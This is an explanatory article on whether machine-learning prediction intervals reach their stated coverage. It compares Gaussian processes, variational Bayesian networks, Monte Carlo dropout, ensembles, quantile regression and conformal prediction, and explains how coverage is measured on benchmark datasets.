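# Do prediction intervals contain the truth as often as they claim? Testing the coverage of machine-learning uncertainty methods

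## What does a 95% prediction interval promise?

Regression models predict a number, such as a price, a temperature or the length of a hospital stay. Most return a single best guess, with no indication of how far off it may be. A prediction interval is a range with a stated probability of containing one unseen outcome. Anyone with enough predictions and their outcomes can check that probability by counting how often the intervals contain the outcomes.

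Banks with thousands of mortgages cannot send an appraiser to every home, so they use automated valuation models, which estimate a home's price from features such as location, size and floor. Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction*, studied 26,362 sales of flats in Oslo from 2016 and 2017, with a mean price of 4.28 million kroner. Their model's estimate was within 20% of the sale price for 93.8% of the test flats. A 95% interval around an estimate of 4.3 million kroner would therefore have to extend slightly more than 20% either way, from about 3.4 to 5.2 million.

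The 95% in that claim is the nominal level. Statisticians write it as 1 − α, where α is the share of misses that the user will tolerate, here 0.05. To test the claim, one sets aside sales that played no part in building the model, computes an interval for each, and counts the true prices that fall inside. Their share is the empirical coverage, which some papers call PICP, for prediction interval coverage probability:

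empirical coverage = (number of test cases with L(x) ≤ y ≤ R(x)) / (number of test cases)

Here x stands for the features of a case, y for its true outcome, and L and R for the two ends of its interval. If 950 of 1,000 prices fall inside their 95% intervals, the coverage matches the stated level. A count of 880 would be undercoverage, and 990 would be overcoverage.

Width is the average length of the intervals. Hjort and colleagues worked at the 90% level, and their narrowest intervals had a median width of about 32% of the sale price, or about 1.4 million kroner for a flat at the mean price. The coverage was correct even though the intervals were this wide.

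For classification models, which predict a label instead of a number, the counterpart of a prediction interval is a prediction set, a list of labels with a stated probability of including the true one. A doctor's list of possible diagnoses is similar but has no stated probability. The width of a set is the number of labels in it.

### Noise and model uncertainty

An interval has to allow for two kinds of error. Suppose that prices follow y = f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the true average price of flats with features x, and ε is whatever else moved the price of this one. The model does not know f and uses an estimate, f̂. Its error then splits in two:

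y − f̂(x) = [y − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]

The part in the first bracket is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty: variation that the features cannot explain. Valuation models usually lack the floor plan, the standard of the interior and the bidding tactics at the auction. Two flats with identical records can therefore sell for different sums, however many sales the model has learned from. (Noise is relative to the records. Photographs of the kitchen might turn some of it into something a model can predict.)

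The rest is model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty. This is doubt about the fitted function, which more data or a better model would reduce. More than 90% of the Oslo flats measure 100 square metres or less, so a model has few sales to learn from when it predicts the price of a 300-square-metre flat.

### Confidence, prediction and credible intervals

*How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) distinguishes prediction intervals, which should contain an observation y, from confidence intervals, which should contain the true function value f(x). A confidence interval has to allow only for model uncertainty, but a prediction interval must also allow for noise.

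A 95% prediction interval can be far wider than a 95% confidence interval for the average. If we treat the 26,362 sales in the Oslo data as a random sample of a larger market, the 95% confidence interval for the average price in that market extends only about 22,000 kroner either side of 4.28 million. Individual prices have a standard deviation of 1.84 million kroner, so that range would almost never contain the price of the next flat.

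For a straight-line fit with one feature, a single formula shows both. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, an essay on medical machine learning, give the classic 95% prediction interval, which in slightly tidied notation is

ŷ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / ((n − 1)v))

where ŷ is the prediction, t a constant near 2, s the typical size of the model's errors, n the number of training cases, and x̄ and v the mean and variance of the feature in those cases. The 1 under the root stands for noise. The other two terms stand for model uncertainty: they shrink as n grows, and the last one rises as x moves away from the training data. Delete the 1 and what remains is the confidence interval for the average. With 100 training cases and x at the mean, the root is about 1.005 with the 1 and 0.1 without it, so the prediction interval is ten times as wide. With a million cases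 the confidence interval all but vanishes, while the prediction interval stays at about two s either way.

But the narrow confidence interval depends on the assumption that the true relation is a straight line. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that, for continuous features, if a procedure's confidence intervals for f(x) are valid for every possible distribution, they must also contain a new observation with the same probability. Without assumptions about the distribution, the confidence interval therefore loses the advantage of being narrower.

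In Bayesian statistics, the analyst starts with a prior distribution, which expresses beliefs held before seeing the data, and updates it with the data. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the updated probability. The interval may be for a parameter, such as the average price, or for the next outcome, in which case it serves as a prediction interval. According to *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021), a Bayesian interval is a statement about the next value given this one dataset, whereas a frequentist interval describes what the procedure does across many datasets. The paper considers the Bayesian argument more persuasive when an expert uses a carefully chosen prior, but acknowledges that the argument usually needs a correctly specified model and that only the frequentist statement can be refuted.

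### Why anyone can check the number

"Frequentist" coverage is how often intervals contain the true value over repeated use. It can be measured by counting hits, whatever reasoning produced the intervals, so it is as easy to check for Bayesian intervals as for any others. *Constructing Ensembles of Pseudo-Experiments*, a paper for physicists, argues that even Bayesians should care about this frequency, because something is seriously wrong with a 95% credible interval that misses more than 30% of the time.

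Frequentist intervals can also fall short of their stated coverage. *Comment* (2008), a discussion of empirical Bayes methods, describes six procedures for putting 95% intervals on the transplant success rates of different hospitals. In simulations, the four frequentist procedures had coverage between 60% and 90%, while the two with a Bayesian motivation had coverage at or near 95%.

A 95% confidence interval has to reach 95% coverage at every true value, whereas a 95% Bayesian credible interval only has to reach it on average over the values plausible under the prior, so its coverage may fall below 95% for some of them. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) shows how to test whether this difference matters. In its simulation of 1,000 synthetic datasets with different true values, about 5% of the credible intervals missed the true value, as expected. The paper then generated 1,000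 new datasets for each of 20 true values that had been missed. The intervals missed in 4.49% of these 20,000 runs, and in no more than 54 of the 1,000 runs for any single value, so the original misses were due to chance rather than poor coverage at those values.

The way to check coverage depends on the target. Sale prices eventually become public, so a held-out test set is enough to check prediction intervals. Nobody observes f(x), so checking confidence intervals requires simulated data, where the researcher has chosen the truth. The researcher also has to repeat the whole experiment on many datasets, because counting across the cases of a single dataset can mislead. Sluijterman and colleagues give the example of a line through the origin, f(x) = ax. If the confidence interval for the slope a contains the true slope, the resulting band contains f(x) at every x. If it doesn't, the band contains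 f(x) only at the origin. Apart from the origin, the coverage measured on one dataset is therefore either 100% or 0%, even if the procedure is perfect.

### Marginal and conditional coverage

Even for prediction intervals, "95% of the time" leaves open which times. Write C(X) for the interval or set that a method gives for a case with features X, and Y for the true outcome. Marginal coverage is the requirement

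P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The probability here is an average over all cases that may turn up. As *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) spells out for methods that calibrate their intervals on held-out data, it is an average over the draw of those data too. Conditional coverage is the stricter requirement

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

for every x, which means 95% for flats exactly like this one. *Second opinion needed* puts the difference in terms of a cancer patient. Marginal coverage is like quoting the average five-year survival rate for everyone with that cancer, and conditional coverage is like quoting a rate for this patient, given this patient's own clinical features.

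Marginal coverage is a weighted average of conditional coverage, so high coverage in one group can offset low coverage in another. Suppose that 80% of sales are ordinary flats, whose intervals contain the price 98% of the time, and 20% are expensive flats, whose intervals contain it 83% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 83% = 95%. The 95% claim is correct, but the buyer of an expensive flat faces a 17% risk of a miss, more than three times the advertised 5%. The Oslo study found similar unevenness between city districts, and a later section examines how large it can be.

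### Exchangeability and distribution shift

Past coverage is a guide to future coverage only if past and future cases are alike in the right way. The usual condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases does not change their joint distribution. Hjort and colleagues made their data exchangeable by splitting the sales at random into equal training, calibration and test sets, regardless of sale date, so any flat in the test set could just as well have landed in another. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a fixed list are also exchangeable, though they are not independent, because each draw changes what is left. Conformal prediction, a method that sets the size of intervals from errors on held-out data, has the best-known guarantee of marginal coverage, and that guarantee requires nothing stronger than exchangeability.

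If a bank values flats using a model built on sales from 2016 and 2017, prices may have changed since then. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to. Two special cases are covariate shift and label shift. In covariate shift, the mix of features changes but the outcome for given features does not. For example, a bank's portfolio may contain more large flats than the training data, while flats of any given description still sell for the same price as before. In label shift, the mix of outcomes changes but the features that go with each outcome do not. For example, a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. A general rise in prices is neither of these, because the same flat now sells for more.

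### Coverage and the other scores

Researchers began measuring the coverage of neural networks late, and have mostly evaluated their uncertainty in other ways. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the probabilities a model states and the frequencies observed. For example, if a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% chance of heart disease will have it. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, or of the probability density if the outcome is a number.

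ECE is the measure most similar to coverage, since both compare a stated rate with an observed one. When there are many labels, however, ECE usually considers only the most likely label, while coverage considers the whole prediction set. Angelopoulos and colleagues also point out that a constant prediction equal to the overall rate is perfectly calibrated. A model that gave every patient the overall rate of illness as their probability would therefore have an ECE of zero, but it wouldn't help identify who is ill.

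The Brier score and log-likelihood do penalise that model, because they measure predictive accuracy as well as the quality of the uncertainty estimates, but combining the two makes the scores hard to interpret. Sluijterman and colleagues cite the original tests of Monte Carlo dropout, a method that reruns a network many times with random units switched off. Its log-likelihood was as good as or better than that of competing methods on all ten benchmark datasets, but its predictions were also more accurate on nine of them, so the better scores may not reflect better uncertainty estimates. Coverage is easier to interpret in one respect, because its target is known to be 1 − α.

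Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, argue for coverage mainly because users can understand it. A clinician may not know whether a Brier score of 0.12 is good, but can understand "the interval contained the true value 95 times in 100". They add that a few extreme cases can distort log-likelihood. Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to the true label in 99 cases and one in ten billion in the hundredth. That one case triples the average penalty, from about 0.11 to 0.33, but adds at most one miss to a count of coverage. The readability argument is the stronger of the two. The objection about extreme cases doesn't apply to the Brier score, because a single yes-or-no case can add at most 1 to it before averaging. In their own tests on distorted photographs, coverage, ECE and the Brier score also ranked the methods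 in much the same order.

A method can have exactly 95% coverage and still be useless. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a procedure that ignores the data and returns a set containing every number with probability 95% and an empty set with probability 5%. Its coverage is exactly 95%, both marginally and conditionally. Kompa and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report interval width alongside coverage, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. When two methods have equal coverage, they prefer the one with narrower intervals.

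That rule does not settle every comparison. If one method covers 95% with wide intervals and another covers 93% with intervals half as wide, the choice depends on how much harm a miss does, which coverage does not measure. A flat that sells for 10,000 kroner below its interval counts as one miss, and so does a flat that sells for two million below, though only the second is likely to hurt the bank. Kompa and colleagues value coverage's insensitivity to extreme cases, but that insensitivity also gives a lender a reason to look at the size of the misses.

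## How do different methods produce an interval, and what do they leave out?

Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks derive intervals from a probability model, ensembles from the disagreement between several models, and conformal prediction from errors on held-out cases. Quantile regression predicts the endpoints directly. Several popular methods account for noise or for model uncertainty, but not both.

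### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model with a prior on the unknown function f itself. It treats the values of f at any finite set of points as one draw from a joint Gaussian distribution. The user chooses a mean function, often zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). With a typical kernel, the prices of similar flats are highly correlated and those of very different flats are almost independent.

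Once there are outcomes y for some training cases, the standard rules for Gaussian distributions give a prediction and a variance for a new case x. With a mean function of zero they are

prediction = k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k\* + σ²

Here K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training cases, k\* holds those between the training cases and the new one, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A Gaussian variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so the 95% interval is the prediction ± 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Without the final σ², the interval would be for f(x) instead of the next outcome.

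The calculation is exact, which is rare among Bayesian methods, but it takes a lot of memory and computing time. For all 26,362 Oslo sales, K would have almost 700 million entries, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of sales.

The interval's width depends heavily on the kernel. Suppose one flat has been sold, there is no noise, and the prior variance is 1. If the kernel gives the new flat a correlation of 0.9 with the sold one, the variance falls to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If it gives a correlation of 0.1, the variance is still 0.99. Neither figure depends on the price of the sold flat. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) concludes that, with a fixed kernel, the intervals are not well calibrated unless the true function is a draw from the prior with that kernel. The usual remedy is to fit the kernel's parameters to the observed outcomes by maximum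 likelihood or cross-validation.

That remedy helps only if the chosen family of kernels contains a suitable one. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) write in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* that these intervals assume Gaussian data and a covariance function that suits the data, and they expect the intervals to be invalid in general if either assumption fails. In simulations, *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) found substantial undercoverage when the kernel assumed the wrong smoothness. The paper's correction, which uses cross-validation errors, brought coverage closer to nominal than the alternatives did, but coverage was still well below nominal under severe misspecification.

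### Stochastic variational inference

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of practical size, so stochastic variational inference (SVI) looks for the best approximation within a simpler family. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, give every weight its own independent Gaussian, with a mean and a standard deviation to learn. This doubles the number of parameters. Training minimises

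KL[q(w) ‖ P(w)] − E_q[log P(D | w)]

where w stands for the weights, D for the training data, P(w) for the prior and q for the approximating distribution. The first term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior. The second rewards weights that fit the data. At each step the algorithm draws a set of weights from q, computes the gradient of the cost, and adjusts the means and standard deviations.

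The method predicts by drawing many sets of weights from the trained q and running the network with each. The variance of the outputs estimates model uncertainty. The full predictive distribution also includes noise, which under a squared-error loss is Gaussian around the network's output with variance σ², so the interval's endpoints are the average output ± 1.96 · √(variance of the outputs + σ²).

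Coverage here depends on the prior, the noise model and the quality of the approximation. Treating the weights as independent Gaussians is a strong simplification. Suppose that floor area and number of rooms rise together in the training data. The data then determine the sum of the two features' weights well but their difference poorly. Suppose also that each weight has a standard deviation of 1 in the true posterior, with a correlation of −0.9 between them. Their difference then has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 + 1.8) = 1.95. The independent Gaussians that minimise the loss each have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44, which gives the difference a standard deviation of only 0.62. The predicted price of a large flat with few rooms depends on that difference, so its model uncertainty is about a third of what it should be.

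Even an exact posterior would not usually guarantee coverage with finite data. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), Bayesian credible intervals typically have frequentist coverage guarantees only in the limit of unlimited data.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting: during training, the network runs with a random selection of its units switched off. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that this amounts to approximate variational inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that stacks several Gaussian processes. Their method leaves dropout on after training and runs the network T times on the same case. The prediction is the average output, and

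variance = (sample variance of the T outputs) + 1/τ, with τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

In the second formula, p is the probability of keeping a unit, N the number of training cases, λ the strength of the penalty on large weights, and l the prior's length scale. The endpoints are again the average ± 1.96 standard deviations.

The method is attractive because it works on any network that already uses dropout, with no retraining. Its noise term, 1/τ, is less satisfactory because it is the same for every case and is calculated from settings, not from the size of the errors. For example, halving l quadruples the assumed noise variance even though the outcomes are the same. The interval therefore accounts realistically for noise only if somebody has tuned these settings to the data.

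The spread of the outputs also depends on the dropout rate. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, doubt the Bayesian interpretation because any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, and a dropout rate fixed in advance does not. They find it more plausible to regard the T runs as an ensemble of networks that share their weights.

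### Ensembles of plain networks

An ordinary ensemble consists of several networks, often five, with the same architecture and training data. Only the random starting weights and the order of the data differ. Training can end in many solutions that fit about equally well, so the networks give different predictions, especially far from the training data.

A common shortcut treats the differences between the networks' predictions as the whole uncertainty. Each network minimises squared error and returns one number. The interval's endpoints are either the average ± 1.96 standard deviations of those numbers, or their 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. But a network trained this way estimates f(x), the average price of such flats, so the networks differ only in their estimates of that average. As Valdenegro-Toro (2026) explains in the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, an ensemble of this kind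 estimates model uncertainty only.

For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the ensemble's average misses f(x) by an error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose the networks' predictions also have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the ensemble measures its model uncertainty perfectly. The "95%" interval is then ±1.96 × 0.3 = ±0.59. But the difference between the prediction and the actual outcome has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.3²) = 1.04, because it includes the noise. If the errors are Gaussian, the interval contains the outcome about 43% of the time.

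The same interval contains f(x) 95% of the time, so it is a good confidence interval mislabeled as a prediction interval. More data make the problem worse. If a larger training set reduces both the error and the spread to 0.1, the interval shrinks to ±0.20 and coverage drops to about 15%, although the predictions have improved. Leaving out the noise matters little when the noise is small. With a noise of 0.1 and the original 0.3 for error and spread, coverage is about 94%, so the same method can come close to its claimed coverage on one dataset and fall far short on another.

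Lakshminarayanan and colleagues demonstrated the effect on real data by training five plain networks to predict a song's release year and building intervals from the spread of their predictions. The 80% intervals contained only 20% of the test outcomes. If the errors were roughly Gaussian, the spread was about a fifth of what it should have been.

They also compared an ensemble of five plain networks with a single network that predicts its own noise. On data from a power plant, the typical error was almost the same, 4.08 for the ensemble and 4.10 for the single network, but the average log-likelihood penalty was 35.78 for the ensemble and 2.82 for the single network. Almost all of that gap therefore comes from the uncertainty estimates.

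### Ensembles that also predict the noise

The full method that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues propose, known as deep ensembles, repairs the omission. Every network has two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and training minimises

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

Training cases have no variance labels, so the model learns σ² through the loss. A small σ² makes errors add more to the loss, while a large one raises the first term. For a given squared error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals it. Over many similar cases, the second output therefore ends up near their average squared error, and it can be larger for expensive flats than for ordinary ones.

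For an ensemble of M networks, the combined mean μ\* is the average of the means μₘ, and the combined variance is

σ\*² = (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ\*)² + (1/M) Σ σₘ²

The first sum is the spread of the means, which represents model uncertainty, and the second is the average predicted noise variance. The interval's endpoints are μ\* ± 1.96σ\*.

Suppose five networks value a flat at 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5 million kroner, and each predicts a noise standard deviation of 0.4 million. The variance of the five valuations is 0.02 and the noise variance is 0.16, so the total variance is 0.18. This gives a 95% interval from about 3.5 to 5.1 million. An interval based only on the spread of the valuations would run from about 4.0 to 4.6 million.

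This interval contains both components, but it can still fail. It is based on a Gaussian distribution around the mean, so it is symmetric even where prices have a long upper tail. The networks learn the noise from their errors on the training data, so a network that overfits will underestimate the noise in new cases. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that their training criterion may overfit. Finally, a mistake that all the networks share does not widen the spread between them. If all five overvalue a certain kind of flat by one σ\*, coverage for those flats falls from 95% to 83%.

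### Quantile regression

Quantile regression predicts the endpoints directly, without first estimating a distribution. The 97.5% quantile for a flat is the price that 97.5% of such flats stay below. For a 95% interval, a model is trained to predict the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles from the features, and these become L(x) and R(x).

The trick is in the loss function, known as the pinball loss. For the quantile at level τ (a different τ from the one in dropout) and an estimate q, it is

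τ (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise

At τ = 0.975, the loss is 0.975 for each krone by which the price exceeds the estimate and 0.025 for each krone by which it falls short. Raising the estimate by one krone lowers the total loss by 0.975 for each price above the estimate and raises it by 0.025 for each price below. The two effects cancel when there are 39 prices below the estimate for every one above, which puts the estimate at the 97.5% quantile.

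Because the model learns from actual prices, its quantiles include the noise in those prices. They need no Gaussian assumption, and the interval can be lopsided or wider for some flats than for others. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) point out in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* that the quantiles don't account for model uncertainty. A single network gives an interval for a 300-square-metre flat just as it does for a 60-square-metre one, and nothing in the output shows how few large flats it has learned from.

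Coverage then depends on how well the model estimates the quantiles, and data are scarcest in the tails. With 1,000 training sales, only about 25 prices lie above the 97.5% quantile, and the model has to estimate from them how that quantile varies with every feature. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, warn that the lack of a guarantee for finite samples "can sometimes be disastrous", and cite earlier work in which the coverage of quantile networks depended heavily on the training settings.

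Separately estimated quantiles can also cross, which puts the lower endpoint above the upper one. Romano and colleagues saw this very rarely with the 5% and 95% quantiles. For linear quantile models, *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression* (2025) proves that crossing is unlikely once the training set is large enough.

### Split conformal prediction

All the methods so far need the model, or the noise, to be approximately right. Split conformal prediction drops that requirement. It takes any model that makes point predictions, measures how wrong the model was on cases it did not learn from, and uses those errors to set the width. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, give the procedure in a form equivalent to this:

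1. Split the data at random into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Fit a model f̂ on the training set only.
3. For each calibration case, compute the score s = |y − f̂(x)|.
4. Sort the scores and let d be the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, set d to infinity.
5. For a new case x, return the interval from f̂(x) − d to f̂(x) + d.

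With 999 calibration sales and a 95% level, k is 950. If the 950th smallest error is 900,000 kroner, every flat's interval extends 900,000 kroner on either side of its estimate.

The guarantee comes from a short argument about ranks. The new flat has a score too, |y − f̂(x)|, though nobody can compute it until the flat is sold. The model came from separate data, so it treats the calibration flats and the new flat alike. If these flats are exchangeable, their n + 1 scores are exchangeable as well, and the new score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The interval contains the price exactly when the new score is at most d. Without ties, that happens when the new score ranks k-th or lower among the n + 1, which has probability

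k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

This argument doesn't require f̂ to be accurate, the noise to be Gaussian or the sample to be large. Since k exceeds (n + 1)(1 − α) by less than one, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), unless scores tie, which can push it higher. With 999 calibration cases and no ties, coverage lies between 95% and 95.1%.

The "+ 1" counts the new case, and it matters when n is small. With 20 calibration cases, 95% of 20 is 19, but using the 19th smallest score would give coverage of only 19/21, or 90%. The rule uses the 20th, which gives 20/21, or 95.2%. With 18 cases, k is 19, but there are only 18 scores, so the interval has to be infinite to reach 95% coverage.

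The calibration cases have to be separate because a model's errors on its own training data are too small. A flexible network may reproduce every training price exactly, and intervals based on those errors would then have zero width. Full conformal prediction, the original version, needs no split. It adds the new flat to the data at each candidate price, refits the model, and keeps that price unless the new flat's error ranks among the largest. Refitting for every candidate is usually too slow for large models.

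A held-out error y − f̂(x) already contains both the noise and the error in the fitted function, so the method doesn't need to estimate them separately. A poor model therefore gets the same guarantee as a good one, but its intervals are wider. The guarantee is only marginal, and if prices have risen since the calibration sales, the rank argument no longer holds. A later section covers weighted versions that can correct for some kinds of change.

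The basic version also gives every case the same width. Errors on expensive flats tend to be larger in kroner, so a single d for the whole market would make intervals too wide for most flats and too narrow for the expensive ones. A common modification divides each error by a predicted error size σ̂(x) and uses f̂(x) ± d·σ̂(x) as the interval. The guarantee still holds if σ̂ is fitted only on the training set. Romano and colleagues point out that the model predicting error sizes must then learn from training errors, which are misleadingly small. If a network fits its training data almost perfectly, those errors contain little information about where the larger errors will occur.

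### Conformalised quantile regression

Romano and colleagues combined the two previous ideas. Quantile regression has intervals that vary in width but no guarantee, while split conformal prediction has the guarantee but a fixed width. Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) fits the lower and upper quantiles, L(x) and R(x), on the training set, and then computes for each calibration case the score

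s = max(L(x) − y, y − R(x))

The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer endpoint of the raw interval, counted as positive if the outcome is outside the interval and negative if it is inside. If the raw interval for a flat runs from 3.6 to 5.0 million kroner, a sale at 5.2 million gives a score of 0.2 million, and a sale at 4.8 million gives −0.2 million. As before, d is the k-th smallest score, and the final interval runs from L(x) − d to R(x) + d. A positive d widens intervals that were too narrow, and a negative d shrinks intervals that were too wide. The outcome falls inside the final interval exactly when its score is at most d, so the same argument about ranks gives the same guarantee.

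Romano and colleagues compared the methods on eleven datasets at the 90% level, with outcomes divided by their average size. With neural networks, the average width was 2.16 for basic split conformal prediction, 1.81 for the version with scaled errors and 1.40 for CQR. All three had coverage close to 90%. The raw quantile network produced wider intervals than CQR, averaging 1.49, and its coverage was slightly below 90%. This is surprising because CQR sets aside half of its training data for calibration. Romano and colleagues give two possible explanations. The signed score can shrink intervals that are too wide, and CQR let them tune the quantile levels without losing the coverage guarantee.

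CQR adds the same d to every interval, so only the underlying quantile model can make widths differ between cases. If that model is badly wrong about expensive flats, a single constant will not correct it. The guarantee also covers both ends together, so the misses may all fall on one side. A bank that lends against flats cares more about prices below the interval than above it. Romano and colleagues offer a version that corrects each endpoint separately, which controls the misses on each side. For neural networks, this version raised the average width from 1.40 to 1.58.

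### One name, several recipes

Papers that report the coverage of "ensembles" or "dropout" do not all construct the same intervals:

| Method | Source | How the uncertainty is computed | Noise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Kompa and colleagues | 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of 40 plain networks | None |
| Ensemble | Lakshminarayanan and colleagues | Combined variance of 5 networks | Predicted for each case |
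| Dropout | Kompa and colleagues | 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of 200 runs | None |
| Dropout | Gal and Ghahramani | Variance of the runs plus 1/τ | One constant |
| Dropout | Dewolf and colleagues | Variance of the runs plus average predicted variance | Predicted for each case |

Kompa and colleagues cite the deep ensembles paper for their ensembles and the original dropout paper for their dropout networks, but they report using only the spread of the predictions to build the intervals. For SVI and Gaussian processes, they used posterior variances instead. Their comparison therefore tests these ways of building intervals as much as the methods themselves. By the arithmetic above, a plain ensemble should severely undercover on noisy data, and such a result would tell us little about an ensemble that also predicts the noise.

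A published formula can also be unreliable. For linear regression, Kompa and colleagues print a formula that omits the 1 under the square root, which accounts for the noise in a new observation. Without it, the formula gives a confidence interval, not a prediction interval. Their intervals still came close to 95% coverage, so their calculation almost certainly included the noise.

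## How is coverage measured, and how certain is the number?

Researchers test prediction intervals in much the same way whatever method produced them. They hold out a random part of a dataset, fit the model on the rest, form an interval for each held-out case, and count how many intervals contain the true value. They then repeat this with new random splits, average the results, and do the same for other datasets. A published figure such as "94% coverage" is therefore often an average across splits and datasets, and its uncertainty depends on the number of cases, splits and datasets behind it.

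### The UCI collection

Much of the early evidence on neural networks comes from ten regression datasets, usually called the UCI datasets because most are in the University of California, Irvine's public repository. Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, used them to test a new way of training Bayesian neural networks. For eight of the datasets, they made 20 random splits, each with 90% of the rows for training and 10% for testing. They split one of the two largest datasets five times and the other once. Every network had one hidden layer and was trained for 40 passes over the training data.

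This fixed procedure let later researchers compare a new method with published results, and the papers on dropout and deep ensembles both used it. Hernández-Lobato and Adams measured predictive error and log-likelihood, not coverage. Kompa and colleagues later measured coverage on nine of the ten datasets, using splits that Gal and Ghahramani had published. For each network, they tried 100 random combinations of settings and kept the one with the smallest validation error, so they tuned for accuracy rather than coverage.

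Sluijterman and colleagues point out that researchers can often tune a setting, such as the noise variance in dropout, until coverage is right on held-out training data. Good coverage on a similar test set is then unsurprising, and is little evidence that the method would have had good coverage without tuning.

### The error from a finite test set

Suppose a method's intervals contain the outcome with probability p, and the n test cases are independent. Each case is then like the toss of a biased coin, with variance p(1 − p), and the share of hits has a standard error of

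√(p(1 − p) / n)

At p = 0.95, a test set of 10,000 cases gives a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. The yacht dataset has only 308 rows, so a 10% test set has about 31 cases and a standard error of almost 4 points:

| Dataset | Outcome | Rows | Cases in a 10% test set | Standard error at 95% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | Resistance of sailing yachts | 308 | 31 | 3.9 |
| Boston | House prices | 506 | 51 | 3.1 |
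| Energy | Energy efficiency of buildings | 768 | 77 | 2.5 |
| Concrete | Compressive strength | 1,030 | 103 | 2.1 |
| Wine | Quality of red wines | 1,599 | 160 | 1.7 |
| Kin8nm | Movement of a robot arm | 8,192 | 819 | 0.8 |
| Power plant | Electrical output | 9,568 | 957 | 0.7 |
| Naval | Behaviour of a ship's propulsion | 11,934 | 1,193 | 0.6 |
| Protein | Protein structure | 45,730 | 4,573 | 0.3 |
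| Year | Release year of songs | 515,345 | 51,535 | 0.1 |

A yacht test has 31 cases, so measured coverage cannot be exactly 95%. It is 93.5% if 29 intervals contain their outcomes and 96.8% if 30 do. If a method's true coverage is 95%, all 31 intervals will contain their outcomes 20% of the time. If its true coverage is 90%, at least 29 will do so 39% of the time. One test can therefore reveal a very bad method, but it can hardly distinguish 90% coverage from 95%.

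Halving the standard error requires four times as many test cases. Measuring coverage to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 test cases when the true coverage is 95% and about 3,500 when it is 90%.

In practice p is unknown, and using the measured share in its place to estimate the standard error works badly near 100%. After 31 hits in 31 cases, the estimate would be zero. Wilson's interval avoids this by calculating the standard error separately for each possible p and including every p within 1.96 standard errors of the measured share. For 31 hits out of 31, it runs from 89% to 100%.

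The formula also needs independent test cases. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) tests models that imitate physics simulations. The models make predictions for many places and times in each simulated run, and the intervals within a run tend to contain or miss the true values together. The paper therefore counts each run as one case when it computes standard errors, which leaves only 24 cases in one of its test sets. Fuad, Adnan and Al Aziz (2026), in *A Physics-Informed Hybrid Forward-Inverse Machine Learning Framework*, predict how closely dyed fabric will match a target colour. Several of their records can come from the same dye recipe, so they estimate the uncertainty of coverage by resampling whole recipes 2,000 times.

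### Twenty splits are not twenty tests

Twenty splits of the yacht data produce about 620 test predictions from only 308 rows. On average, each row appears in two of the 20 test sets, and any two training sets share about 90% of their rows. If a method's interval misses an unusual yacht in one split, its interval will probably miss again the next time that yacht is in a test set.

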